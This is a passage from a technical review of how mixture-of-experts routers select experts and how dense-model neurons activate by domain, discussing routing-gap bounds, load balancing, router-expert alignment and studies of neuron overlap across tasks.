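Two hidden states with similar router scores can still select different experts, because the router keeps only the top $k$. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the $k$-th highest score and the next highest. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that the selected set stays the same if every score changes by less than $\gamma/2$. Every selected expert initially scores at least $\gamma$ higher than every unselected one, and two changes smaller than $\gamma/2$ cannot close that gap.

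Suppose a router selects 2 of 4 experts and a token's scores are 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.5. The gap between the second and third scores is 0.1, so the selection stays the same if each score changes by less than 0.05. If a second token's scores are 3.0, 2.04, 2.06 and 0.5, expert 3 replaces expert 2, although no score differs by more than 0.06 from the first token's. For a token with scores of 3.0, 2.5, 1.1 and 0.5, the gap is 1.4, so the selection stays the same if each score changes by less than 0.7.

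The condition also translates into a distance between hidden states. If $p_e$ is the router's row for expert $e$, that expert's score changes by $p_e \cdot \Delta$, which is at most $\|p_e\|\,\|\Delta\|$. Two tokens therefore select the same experts whenever

$$\|\Delta\| < \frac{\gamma}{2\max_e \|p_e\|}.$$

Each hidden state is surrounded by a ball within which the selection cannot change. The ball's radius depends on the gap between the token's lowest selected router score and its highest unselected one. Experts $e$ and $f$ swap rank where $(p_e - p_f)\cdot x = 0$, which is a flat boundary. The router therefore divides hidden-state space into flat-sided regions, one for each possible set of experts. If two hidden states lie in the same region, so does every point on the line between them.

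Many tokens lie close to a boundary where the selection of experts changes. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small MoE models repeatedly with the same data and random seed, changing only the division of work among processors, which alters the order of additions and so the last digits of the results. Xin measured the gap between the scores of the last expert selected and the first one left out. After eight training steps, if one routing decision was picked at random from those that differed between two runs and another from those that didn't, the one that differed had the smaller gap 97% to 100% of the time. Later the weights drifted apart, and decisions with wide gaps changed too. Xin counts a decision as a near-tie if its gap is below 1% of the spread of the token's scores. Near-ties are more common with more experts, because the scores around the cutoff lie closer together. They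 made up 2.7% of decisions in a model that selected 2 of 8 experts, and 23% in one of the same size that selected 16 of 64.

Larger models can have the same problem after training. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same MoE model was run on two software engines. On average, the engines selected different sets of four experts in 3.69 of 24 layers per token position, and only 8.0% of positions had the same sets in every layer. Even a single text may therefore take different routes when it is run twice, so requiring identical routes through all layers is too strict a test of whether two texts share a pathway.

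A changed selection also makes the layer's output jump. The jump is often small, since the $k$-th expert has the lowest weight of those selected, but later layers receive a slightly different hidden state and may also select differently. The two engines' output scores differed more at positions where more layers disagreed. This correlation doesn't show that the disagreements caused the score differences, because a larger numerical error could cause both.

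### The same argument for neurons

The input to a dense MLP block's nonlinear function, the *pre-activation*, is also linear in the hidden state. For neuron $i$ it is $u_i \cdot x + b_{1,i}$, so it differs between two tokens by $u_i \cdot \Delta$, whose magnitude is at most $\|u_i\|\,\|\Delta\|$. A ReLU neuron stays on or off if this change is smaller than the pre-activation's distance from zero. The factor of one half is not needed here because the threshold is fixed, whereas two experts' scores can move in opposite directions.

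ReLU never enlarges a difference between two pre-activations, and SiLU enlarges it by about 10% at most, so close pre-activations produce close activations. In gated MLPs, the activation is a product of two terms, so the change also depends on the size of each term.

The half-gap condition also applies when a researcher selects the most active neurons, but to the scores on either side of the cutoff. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the last neuron selected and the first one left out will usually be almost tied, so even very similar hidden states will give slightly different sets, with the differences concentrated near the cutoff. The fraction of neurons the sets share falls gradually as hidden states move apart, which makes it a more suitable measure than exact agreement.

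Unlike a router, a dense block has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so almost any change in the hidden state changes some pre-activation. Similar hidden states are therefore sufficient and nearly necessary for two tokens to have similar pre-activations throughout the block. This may not hold after the nonlinear function, which discards information.

For attention heads, the argument also requires the hidden states at earlier tokens to be similar. The weight that a head gives to an earlier token depends on the product of that token's hidden state and the current token's. Two texts can therefore have nearly the same hidden state at their last token and still produce different attention there if their earlier tokens differ.

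### What load balancing does to shared directions

Hidden states at one layer often have a large component in common. If this component favoured a few experts, almost every token would go to them. Wang and colleagues show how load balancing counteracts this. They write each hidden state as $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and the individual parts $\xi_i$ average to zero, and they use a simplified loss that compares average expert use with an equal share for each of $E$ experts:

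$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{softmax}(Px_i) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1}\Big\|^2.$$

Softmax is the function that turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. For small scores $z$ with mean $\bar z$, softmax is approximately linear:

$$\text{softmax}(z) \approx \frac{1}{E}\big(\mathbf{1} + z - \bar z\,\mathbf{1}\big).$$

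Averaging over tokens removes the $\xi_i$, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} \approx \frac{1}{E^2}\,\big\|P\mu - \overline{P\mu}\,\mathbf{1}\big\|^2,$$

where $\overline{P\mu}$ is the mean entry of $P\mu$. The loss is near zero only if $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score. Such a shift leaves the ranking unchanged, so the selection depends only on how tokens differ from the average.

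The derivation assumes small router scores and a router trained only on the load-balancing loss. Real routers also train to predict text, so Wang and colleagues expect the effect to be partial. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing loss, hidden states within a sequence became more alike in the deeper layers, but router scores did not, and the router gave less weight to the direction those states shared. Wang and colleagues found no such suppression in Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its experts without an auxiliary loss. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of load balancing, because Trinity's developers also used a different optimizer and its hidden states did not become more alike with depth.

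The loss's effect on coupling depends on what the tokens in a training batch have in common. In a varied batch, $\mu$ is common to all domains, so removing it from the selection gives the differences between domains more influence. If most of the batch is mathematics, $\mu$ includes whatever distinguishes mathematics, and the loss discourages the router from using it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why expert specialization collapses when developers balance load over small batches.

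### Why an expert's neurons match its router

The argument so far would allow a router to send similar tokens to an expert that is no better suited to them than any other. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, explain why the two should come to match. *Router-expert alignment* is the tendency of a router's direction for an expert to match that expert's own input weights. (They call it "geometric coupling", but it is a relation between weights within a layer and does not involve domains.)

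Training adjusts weights along the gradient of the loss $L$. The router's row $p_e$ affects the loss only through the score $g_e = p_e \cdot x$. Each row $v$ of the expert's gate and up matrices affects it only through $v \cdot x$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_e} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial g_e}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial (v \cdot x)}\,x.$$

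When a token is sent to an expert, the gradients for the expert's router row and for each of its neurons' input weights are both the token's hidden state multiplied by a number. An unselected expert adds nothing to the output, so neither its weights nor its router row receives a gradient from that token's prediction loss. Over many steps, the router row and the expert's input weights therefore both accumulate weighted sums of the hidden states sent to that expert.

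This shared history does not guarantee alignment, because the weights in the two sums differ and can have opposite signs. If an expert processes two tokens with perpendicular hidden states $a$ and $b$ of equal length, the router row might accumulate $a + b$ while a neuron accumulates $a - b$, and these sums are perpendicular. Ahrac and colleagues add that AdamW, the usual optimizer, rescales each coordinate of the update separately, which changes the update's direction.

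They therefore looked for alignment in three trained models: OLMoE (an open model with 64 experts per layer), DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They compared the router's score for each selected expert with the size of that expert's pre-activations, using the final tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. Higher scores went with larger pre-activations in all three models. In a model of their own, the correlation was weaker when they paired router rows with the wrong experts, so the correlation does not come merely from some hidden states producing large values everywhere.

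Comparing selected with unselected experts gave a less uniform result. In OLMoE, selected experts had larger gate and up pre-activations in all 16 layers. In Qwen, the gate values were larger in all 48 layers but the up values in only 13. In DeepSeek, the up values were larger in 39 of 40 layers but the gate values in only 22. Alignment is therefore present in all three models, but in Qwen and DeepSeek it appears mainly in one of the two matrices.

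The cosine similarity between a router row and its expert's gate rows can also be negative. Li, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts*, trained seven small MoE models and tracked this similarity. It peaked at 0.2 to 0.4 within the first few hundred steps. In one layer it later turned negative in all seven models, while in another it stayed positive for most of training. A negative value means that a higher router score pushes the gate pre-activations down. Ahrac and colleagues' measure does not distinguish positive from negative similarity, because it records only the size of the pre-activations, not their sign.

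Ahrac and colleagues tested whether experts use the information along the router's direction by removing it from the experts' inputs in one OLMoE layer at a time. They kept the selection and the routing weights fixed, so the change could affect only the computation inside the experts. As controls, they removed 32 other directions, perpendicular to the router's and derived from the same experts' weights. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control. In layer 13, removing it lowered the loss slightly, and every control left the loss higher than that.

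This is good evidence that experts use the router's direction, but weaker evidence that they depend on it more than on other directions. In every layer except layer 14, removing at least one of the control directions did more damage than removing the router's. Tokens reached these experts because their hidden states scored highly along the router's direction, so removing it may take away more of the input than removing a typical control. A comparison with controls that remove an equal amount of the input would settle this.

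If alignment holds, texts that a router sends to the same expert should also tend to activate similar neurons inside it. Ahrac and colleagues build on this idea with a router that tracks the average hidden state of each expert's past tokens, and it works almost as well as a learned router.

### Which directions decide

Wang and colleagues measure similarity in the principal subspace, but a router's scores depend only on the part of the hidden state that lies in the span of the router's rows. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits each hidden state exactly into this part and a perpendicular remainder. The part in the span has at most as many dimensions as there are experts. In OLMoE that is 64 of 2,048, and one of the 64 does not affect the selection, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking.

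Labzin and colleagues asked whether the principal subspace would do as well. They removed this common shift by subtracting the mean router row from every row, which leaves 63 directions in OLMoE. They compared these with the top 63 principal components of the hidden states by training a linear decoder on each set to reconstruct the router's scores. *Top-k recall* is the share of the router's selected experts that also rank in the top $k$ by reconstructed score. The last column of the table gives the recall of a random selection.

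| Model | Directions kept | Recall, router's directions | Recall, principal components | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 31 | 0.999 | 0.798 | 0.250 |
| OLMoE | 63 | 0.998 | 0.669 | 0.125 |
| Phi-tiny | 15 | 0.989 | 0.405 | 0.125 |
| IBM shared-expert model | 61 | 0.998 | 0.589 | 0.097 |

The values for the router's own directions are almost 1 by construction, since these directions contain everything that determines the router's scores. The column for principal components is more informative. In OLMoE, the top 63 components miss a third of the selected experts, although they do far better than chance. All four models are fairly small, and the text came from a single Wikipedia-based dataset.

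The result does not contradict the bound, which holds for any $r$, but it does undermine the assumption that the remainder is negligible. At $r = 63$ the remainder clearly affects which experts the router selects. A larger subspace makes the remainder smaller, but Wang and colleagues' data suggest that it still matters at $r = 1{,}200$. When they kept only the top 1,200 of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert rarely changed, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for over 40% of tokens. Some of these changes are harmless, because experts that swap places within the top $k$ remain selected. A remainder can be small compared with the total difference between two tokens and still exceed the gap between the router's scores for two experts ranked next to each other.

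Routers do use the dominant directions, however. Across six models, Ye and colleagues found that router weights tend to be largest on the coordinates where hidden states have the largest values, with a correlation of about 0.6. A simple classifier using only the top 2% of coordinates could predict the top-ranked expert with 38% to 78% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 4% for random coordinates. Together, these findings suggest that a few strong directions largely determine the choice of an expert with a clear lead, while the last places in the top $k$ depend on weaker directions.

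Two texts can have similar hidden states by an overall measure such as cosine similarity and still be routed to different experts, or have very different hidden states and be routed to the same ones. Ye and colleagues found that a text's language and each token's identity and position are encoded mainly in the part of the hidden state that cannot affect the router, especially in the middle layers. That part has many times more dimensions than the part that can affect the router, which gives it an advantage when the two are compared. A feature encoded there can still correlate with expert choice if it tends to occur together with features that affect the router. So even if a classifier can read a text's domain from the full hidden state, the router may not use the domain.

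### Whether domains occupy separate regions

None of this theory implies that mathematics and medicine have different hidden states. That is an empirical question.

Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, recorded hidden states at the last token of questions in mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities. The hidden states separated by domain in four dense models, though those for mathematics and biomedicine were close together in the initial tests. Their main statistic is the standard deviation across the entries of a hidden state, which reflects the vector's size more than its direction. The rescaling step before each router and MLP block largely removes differences in size, so such differences would not by themselves lead the model to select different components.

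*Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) gives evidence about direction by showing that the hidden states of questions from 14 high-school subjects formed visible clusters in early, middle and late layers. The clusters were plotted with t-SNE, a two-dimensional mapping that preserves local neighbourhoods but distorts larger distances, so the plot does not show how far apart the subjects are.

Hidden states can reflect a prompt's format instead of its subject. In a pilot experiment for *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), the final-token states of multiple-choice questions clustered by the answer letter the model was about to give rather than by subject. The main experiments therefore left out the answer choices and averaged hidden states over all tokens.

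Separation also depends on how distinct the categories are. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) compares pairs of text categories using a ratio that is about 1 when cosine similarity does not separate them. The ratio exceeded 1.4 for a clearly distinct pair that included Shakespeare, and fell to about 1 for the most ambiguous pair. In a comparison of six categories, hate speech and text without hate speech had the most similar neuron activity, even though people regard the distinction as important. They were more similar than two branches of computer science.

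Wang and colleagues took 100 sequences of mathematics and 100 of general web text, and compared the average hidden states and expert use of every pair. Pairs from different datasets tended to have less similar hidden states than pairs from the same dataset, and sequences with similar hidden states used similar experts. Coupling predicts this pattern, although the datasets differ in vocabulary and style as well as subject.

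Separate domains could still share experts, because one region of hidden-state space can contain several distant clusters. Lasy and colleagues found that the features that best predict when a single expert is used fall into about 11 unrelated groups on average. Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, compared the hidden states that go to different experts in Mixtral and a Qwen model. For each expert, Liu took the subspace spanned by the five directions in which its inputs vary most, then measured the angles between different experts' subspaces. In a middle layer of Mixtral, the average distance based on these angles was 2.5, where 0 means identical subspaces and 3.5 means perpendicular ones. Random subspaces of this size would be almost perpendicular, so the experts' inputs vary along partly shared directions. Inputs to different experts could still lie on opposite sides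 of a routing boundary, because two groups can vary in the same directions around different centres.

Experts specialize when the data consist of well-defined clusters, as in the synthetic experiments that *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) reviews. According to the paper, it remains unclear whether such findings carry over to real language.

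## Recorded activations in dense models

A trained dense transformer with ReLU activates few of its neurons for any one token. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) counted the nonzero activations in such models. In T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons per MLP block, an average of 3.0% were nonzero, or about 92 neurons. In the image model ViT-B16, the figure was 6.3%. Before training, about half of T5's activations were nonzero, because random weights produce positive and negative pre-activations equally often.

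The active neurons differ from token to token. In the first MLP block of T5, about 93.5% of neurons were active for fewer than 10% of 409,600 tokens, but every neuron was active for at least a few.

Sparsity doesn't show that a model has sorted its inputs by subject. When Li, You and colleagues trained the image model on random labels, unrelated to the pictures, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Sparsity also emerged when they trained on images made of random pixels. They suspect that sparsity comes from the training process, and they prove for a simplified model that the first gradient steps push activations down.

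In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters can work without their less active parts. They ran each model twice on each input. The first run used the whole model and recorded which attention heads and MLP neurons produced the largest outputs. The second run used only those. Predictions and task performance stayed about the same with as few as 20% of the heads and 5% of the neurons. The unnecessary heads tended to spread their attention evenly over the text, while the necessary ones concentrated on particular tokens.

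The second run shows that the selected parts are enough, which a recording alone could not show, though a different selection might also have been enough. The method saves no time because it requires a full run first, so Liu and colleagues trained small predictors to guess the active parts in advance. The predictors were accurate only when they had information about the current token's context as well as the token itself, so the active set in OPT depends on more than vocabulary.

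Liu and colleagues also checked that different inputs needed different parts of the model, but they compared individual examples rather than domains. Their result supports sparsity but doesn't show whether two mathematical texts share more of these parts than a mathematical text and a medical one do.

### Gated models have almost no exact zeros

The percentages for T5 and OPT do not apply directly to current models. As *Prox* (2026) explains, gated MLPs have largely replaced the older kind, and Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral all use a version called SwiGLU. In SwiGLU, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate value, passed through SiLU, and a second value $u$. For negative inputs, ReLU returns zero but SiLU returns small negative numbers, down to about −0.28, so counting zeros would classify nearly every neuron as active. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Universal Properties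 of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that methods which depend on exact zeros do not directly apply to such models.

Researchers have to rank neurons instead, and the ranking depends on which of the three values they record. Suppose neuron A has a gate value of −0.25 and a $u$ of 8, while neuron B has a gate value of 1 and a $u$ of 0.5. Their activations are −2 and 0.5. B ranks first by the size of the gate value, but A ranks first by the size of the activation, which is four times as large as B's. A researcher who counts only positive activations would leave A out. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticises earlier searches for language-specific neurons for classifying activations by sign, which could miss information in the negative ones.

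Gated models can still run on a subset of their neurons, but the published subsets are larger than in OPT. In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the half of the neurons with the largest gate values for each token. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 75.2 to 72.9 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 72.8 to 68.2 in Llama 3 8B. OPT performed almost as well with 5% of its neurons as with all of them. The comparison is uneven, though, because the largest OPT model has more than 20 times as many parameters as these two models, usable sparsity grows with model size, and a ranking by gate value ignores $u$.

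Contributions to the residual stream can be concentrated in a few neurons even when activations are not exactly zero. *CASS* (2026) scores each neuron by its contribution, weighted by its activation. In the small gated model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most neurons scored close to zero on coding, mathematics, safety and instruction following, while a few scored highly on each.

### Similar sentences and similar neurons

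In *CoreInfer*, Wang, Vahidian and colleagues (2024) asked whether the active set follows the meaning of a text. They defined the *core neurons* of a sentence in two steps, separately for each layer. For every token, they kept the top fraction $\alpha$ (usually 40%) of the neurons with positive activations. They then counted how many tokens each neuron was kept for and retained the fraction $\beta$ with the highest counts. In a sentence of 20 tokens, a neuron kept for 18 tokens would rank above one that responded very strongly to a single token.

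In the first test, which measured stability, Wang, Vahidian and colleagues added a fluent continuation to texts of 256 tokens. The core neurons changed by 3% with 8 extra tokens and by 6% with 64. Most of this stability is automatic, so it is not strong evidence that a text keeps its pathway. In OPT, later tokens cannot affect the hidden states of earlier ones, so the original 256 tokens select exactly the same neurons. These tokens make up 97% of the shorter extended text and 80% of the longer one, so even an unrelated continuation of 8 tokens could hardly have changed the counts.

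A more informative test is to choose the neurons from the prompt alone and see whether the model can write its answer with them. For long prompts this worked fairly well. With six worked examples in the prompt, OPT-6.7B scored 27.9 BLEU (a measure of agreement with a reference translation) on German-to-English translation, compared with 30.4 for the full model. Without the examples, restricting the model to the chosen neurons lowered the score from 28.7 to 12.2, and for Romanian from 29.0 to 3.4. The neurons that a short prompt activates most often are evidently a poor guide to the ones needed for the answer.

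For short prompts, Wang, Vahidian and colleagues selected neurons using other inputs. They sorted a dataset into groups of similar texts, found the group closest to the new prompt, and used the neurons that occurred most often in that group. The two translation scores recovered to 26.3 and 27.8. This fits the example of a shared pool, in which a single input reveals only part of the pool but many inputs together reveal most of it. The recovery is good evidence of consistency, but showing specificity would also require running the model with the neurons of a wrong group and finding that it does worse. Also, where a dataset had no topic labels, the groups came from clustering the activations, so a group need not match a subject a person would name.

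The tests of meaning support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In OPT-6.7B, the core neurons for news stories clustered visibly by topic (business, sport, science and world affairs) in every layer after the first three. Wang, Vahidian and colleagues also used STS-B and SICK, two collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They measured the overlap of core neurons with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons in either set.

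| Correlation of overlap with ratings | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B | OPT-30B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| SICK | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The relation holds in both gated Llama models and in OPT, so it does not depend on ReLU. But the correlations are moderate, and sentences with similar meanings often share words. Two sports reports might both contain "match" and "season", for example, and these shared tokens would raise the overlap even if context made no difference. Comparing sentences that use the same words with different meanings would separate the effect of context from that of shared tokens.

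### Groups of neurons with a common function

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, started from functions instead of whole texts. They assembled 576 yes-or-no problems. Of these, 529 involved telling apart two senses of a word, 39 involved checking whether a fact of a certain type was correct, and 8 came from standard language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each neuron, they recorded its highest activation in each text and measured how well this value alone predicted the answer. They then compared the most predictive 1% of neurons for different problems.

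In trained models, two problems of the same kind shared more neurons than two problems of different kinds. In models with random weights, the overlap was about 0.01 in both cases, which is the chance level for sets of this size. Some neurons in the trained models were involved in several kinds of problem, since the sets for facts and for language tasks overlapped more than expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such neurons form larger units by dividing each MLP block of T5 into 16 groups with MoEfication, which relies on correlations among neurons. They called the groups experts, although the model remained dense and its computation did not change. They counted a group as functional if it contained significantly more of the best neurons for one kind of problem than an even spread would give. As a control, they divided the neurons at random.

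| Kind of problem | Functional groups, MoEfication | Functional groups, random division |
|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Facts | 21.4% | 6.1% |
| Language tasks | 12.0% | 0.7% |

The random division also produces functional groups, because the significance test treats related problems as independent, and a neuron that performs well on one often performs well on many. The evidence for grouping is therefore the excess over this control, which is large for facts and language tasks and modest for word senses.

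Zhang and colleagues then divided each block more finely, into 96 groups, and added random noise to the groups in the last four layers that were most predictive of four language tasks taken together. Adding noise to 10% of the groups in those layers, or about 3% of all groups in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left T5 performing at chance. Once the disturbed share exceeded 6%, noise in whole groups harmed performance more than noise in the same number of individually chosen neurons, so the neurons in a group seem to work together.

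This shows that the groups matter, but not that they belong to one domain. Zhang and colleagues chose them for their combined value on four tasks, and disturbing them also harmed five other tasks not used in the selection. The groups could perform computations that all these tasks need. The three kinds of problem also differ from domains in the sense used here, since a question about word senses can come from a medical or legal text. Another limitation is that MoEfication works only for models with ReLU.

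Zhao and colleagues looked for similar groups in the gated model Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded gate values for 48 language tasks in 10 categories, with five samples per task. Some neurons were strongly active on every task. The rest had similar activity patterns on related tasks. To locate the selective neurons, they computed each neuron's *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of its average activity across tasks, divided by the mean. Many neurons in the middle layers had high values, while values in the first and last layers were consistently low.

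With only five samples, however, a neuron's average can differ between two tasks just because of which samples they contain. Tasks in one category also tend to share a format, as the earlier comparison of multiple-choice questions and code suggested. Coupling would produce this pattern, but format could also produce much of it.

### How much do different tasks share?

Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, report what look like the clearest numbers for a gated dense model. They ran Llama 3.2 3B on three datasets: everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), news summaries and German-to-English translation. In each layer they ranked neurons by absolute activation and selected the top 40%. They split each dataset into ten chunks of ten prompts. The neurons selected for two chunks of the same dataset overlapped by 58.6% to 69.5% on average, while those selected for different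 tasks overlapped by 24% to 26%.

The paper does not give a formula for overlap, and the choice of formula greatly affects the result. Two random sets that each contain 40% of the neurons have a shared fraction of 40% but a Jaccard index of 25%. Elsewhere, the paper reports an overlap of 68% to 72% for the same three tasks, using 100 prompts each and what seems to be the same selection rule.

| Reported overlap | If it is a shared fraction (chance 40%) | If it is a Jaccard index (chance 25%) |
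|---|---|---|
| Same task: 58.6–69.5% | Above chance | Far above chance |
| Different tasks, one analysis: 68–72% | Above chance | Far above chance |
| Different tasks, other analysis: 24–26% | Far below chance | At chance |

If the 24% to 26% is a shared fraction, tasks share fewer neurons than they would by chance, which is hard to believe in a model where many neurons are active for everything. It is more plausibly a Jaccard index, which would mean that two tasks have no more in common than random sets. Neither reading fits the other analysis, because a shared fraction of 70% corresponds to a Jaccard index of 54%, more than twice the 24% to 26% reported here.

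The 60–70% and 25% overlap figures may differ because they were calculated with different denominators. If the lower figure were the number of shared neurons divided by all neurons in the layer, an overlap of 68% to 72% would become 27% to 29%, which is close to 25%. This is only a guess from the arithmetic. Until someone repeats the measurement with a stated formula, the difference between the two figures is weak evidence that tasks use separate neurons.

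The cross-task figure comes from sets based on 100 prompts, while the within-task figures come from sets based on 10. Larger samples reduce noise, which raises overlap whether or not the tasks are related. The higher cross-task figure therefore does not prove that sets overlap more across tasks than within them. A fair test would use the same number of prompts for both.

Kabakibo and colleagues also ran the model on selected neurons, which avoids the question of formulas. Their system computed 40% of the neurons, with 30% chosen in advance for the task and 10% chosen based on the prompt. They compared it with CoreInfer, which chooses all its neurons from the prompt. On German-to-English translation, Llama 3.2 3B scored 25.7 with their system and 5.0 with CoreInfer. On question answering, Qwen2.5-3B did better with CoreInfer, scoring 32.6 compared with 24.3 with their system. A set chosen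 for a whole task can thus work much better than one chosen from a single prompt, but it doesn't always.

### Neurons that are active for everything

In the analysis with 100 prompts per task, Kabakibo and colleagues found that about 60% of the selected neurons were common to all three tasks. Three random sets of the same size would share only 16% of their neurons. A pathway that looks specific to one task can therefore consist largely of neurons that other tasks also use.

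Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, isolated the extreme cases. They used four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual problems. For every prompt they ranked the neurons in each part of each layer by average absolute activation, and kept those near the top for all four. They then switched off a growing share of the highest-ranked neurons until the model failed. ("Neuron" here also covers single channels in the attention heads' matrices, so the counts are not directly comparable with those for MLP neurons.)

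The resulting sets of *keystone neurons* make up less than 0.2% of all neurons in most models. Llama 3.1 8B has 30 among about 1.2 million. The sets were largely the same across five groups of prompts with different content, with an average Jaccard index between 0.74 and 0.97, depending on the model.

Switching off the keystone neurons reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks in every model, while switching off equally many random neurons usually did little. One benchmark, MMLU, has four options per question, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Ji and colleagues had to switch off about 10% of all neurons at random to get the same result, compared with 0.007% when they switched off the keystone neurons.

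Such neurons matter for mathematics and recur across mathematical texts, but they are not specific to mathematics. The cutoff determines how much they distort a measured overlap. If they make up 0.2% of a model's neurons, they would account for at most 0.5% of a top-40% set, but up to 20% of a top-1% set. A study that selects very few neurons by activation could therefore find high overlap within every domain for reasons unrelated to the domain.

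### Difficulty can look like a domain

Mathematics questions are often harder for a model than questions from other datasets, and difficulty changes activations too. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied the hidden state of the last input token in the final layer. If $T_k$ contains the $k$% of its entries $h_i$ with the largest absolute values, their main measure of sparsity is

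$$S_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

An $S_{10}$ near 1 means that a few entries contain nearly all of the vector's squared length. In Qwen2.5-7B, $S_{10}$ rose steadily with difficulty across 500 mathematics problems at five levels. Because all the problems were mathematical, a change of domain cannot explain the increase.

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues made 10-option multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines harder by adding 5 or 10 plausible wrong answers, leaving the question itself unchanged. Hidden states became sparser with each addition in virtually all disciplines. They also became sparser when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, and when the context grew from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The extra options also lengthen the prompt, so length may account for part of the effect of difficulty.

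If a researcher found sparser activity for competition mathematics than for simple geography questions, the cause could be the subject, the difficulty or the length of the prompts. Comparing easy and hard questions within each subject would help separate these possible causes.

This finding is limited as evidence about pathways. The trend is clear in dataset averages but noisy for single inputs, and the middle layers hardly change. The finding also concerns entries of the hidden state, not MLP neurons. $S_k$ measures how concentrated the vector is but not which entries are large, so two domains could have equal $S_k$ values and use entirely different entries.

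The finding also seems to conflict with CoreInfer, where question answering needed less than 20% of the neurons and translation, which Wang, Vahidian and colleagues regard as more complex, needed about 40%. But the finding concerns how concentrated a single vector is at the end of the model, while CoreInfer measures how many neurons a model needs to write a whole answer. A harder task could end in a more concentrated hidden state and still require more neurons to write the answer.

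### Large activations that do not matter

A neuron can be highly active and have no effect on the answer. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 5 and exactly opposite output vectors. Their contributions to the residual stream cancel, but both neurons would rank near the top by activation, even after weighting by the length of the output vector. A neuron can also write strongly in a direction that no later component reads, or add the same amount to every possible next token's logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

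When two answers are almost tied, a weakly active neuron can also determine which one the model gives, even if its activation is far below the recording cutoff. Recorded overlap between two mathematical texts therefore shows that the same neurons respond to both, but not that the model uses those neurons to do mathematics.

Attribution ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, so it can give different results. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used it to select the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks. The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same broad domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

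## Recorded expert choices in mixture-of-experts models

Recording which experts are active requires no cutoff, unlike recording active neurons, because the router determines exactly which experts run. The recordings have still led to conflicting conclusions: that experts specialize in certain domains, that their activation depends on vocabulary and not on subject, and that every domain relies on the same few experts.

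### Mixtral, OpenMoE and OLMoE

Mistral's Mixtral model has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 for each token. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) ran parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts from different sources, through the model. They measured the share of each source's tokens that went to each expert in the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer. The shares were nearly the same for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers in all three layers. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics exercises had slightly different shares, probably because its language is artificial and narrow.

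They did find patterns at a smaller scale. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did code indentation. In the middle layer, 24% to 28% of tokens had the same top-ranked expert as the token before them, compared with 12.5% for random choices and about 14% in the first layer. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words in the same context, so context seems to have influenced routing in the middle of the network, but without separating the sources. Counting experts one at a time would also miss domains that use the same experts in different pairs.

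*OpenMoE* (2024), which describes an open model family with 32 experts per layer, reports that text from different sources spread almost evenly over the experts, although one expert slightly preferred code and another books. Four programming languages were not routed to distinct experts either. Different natural languages did favour different experts. Simplified and traditional Chinese both favoured experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean both favoured expert 14.

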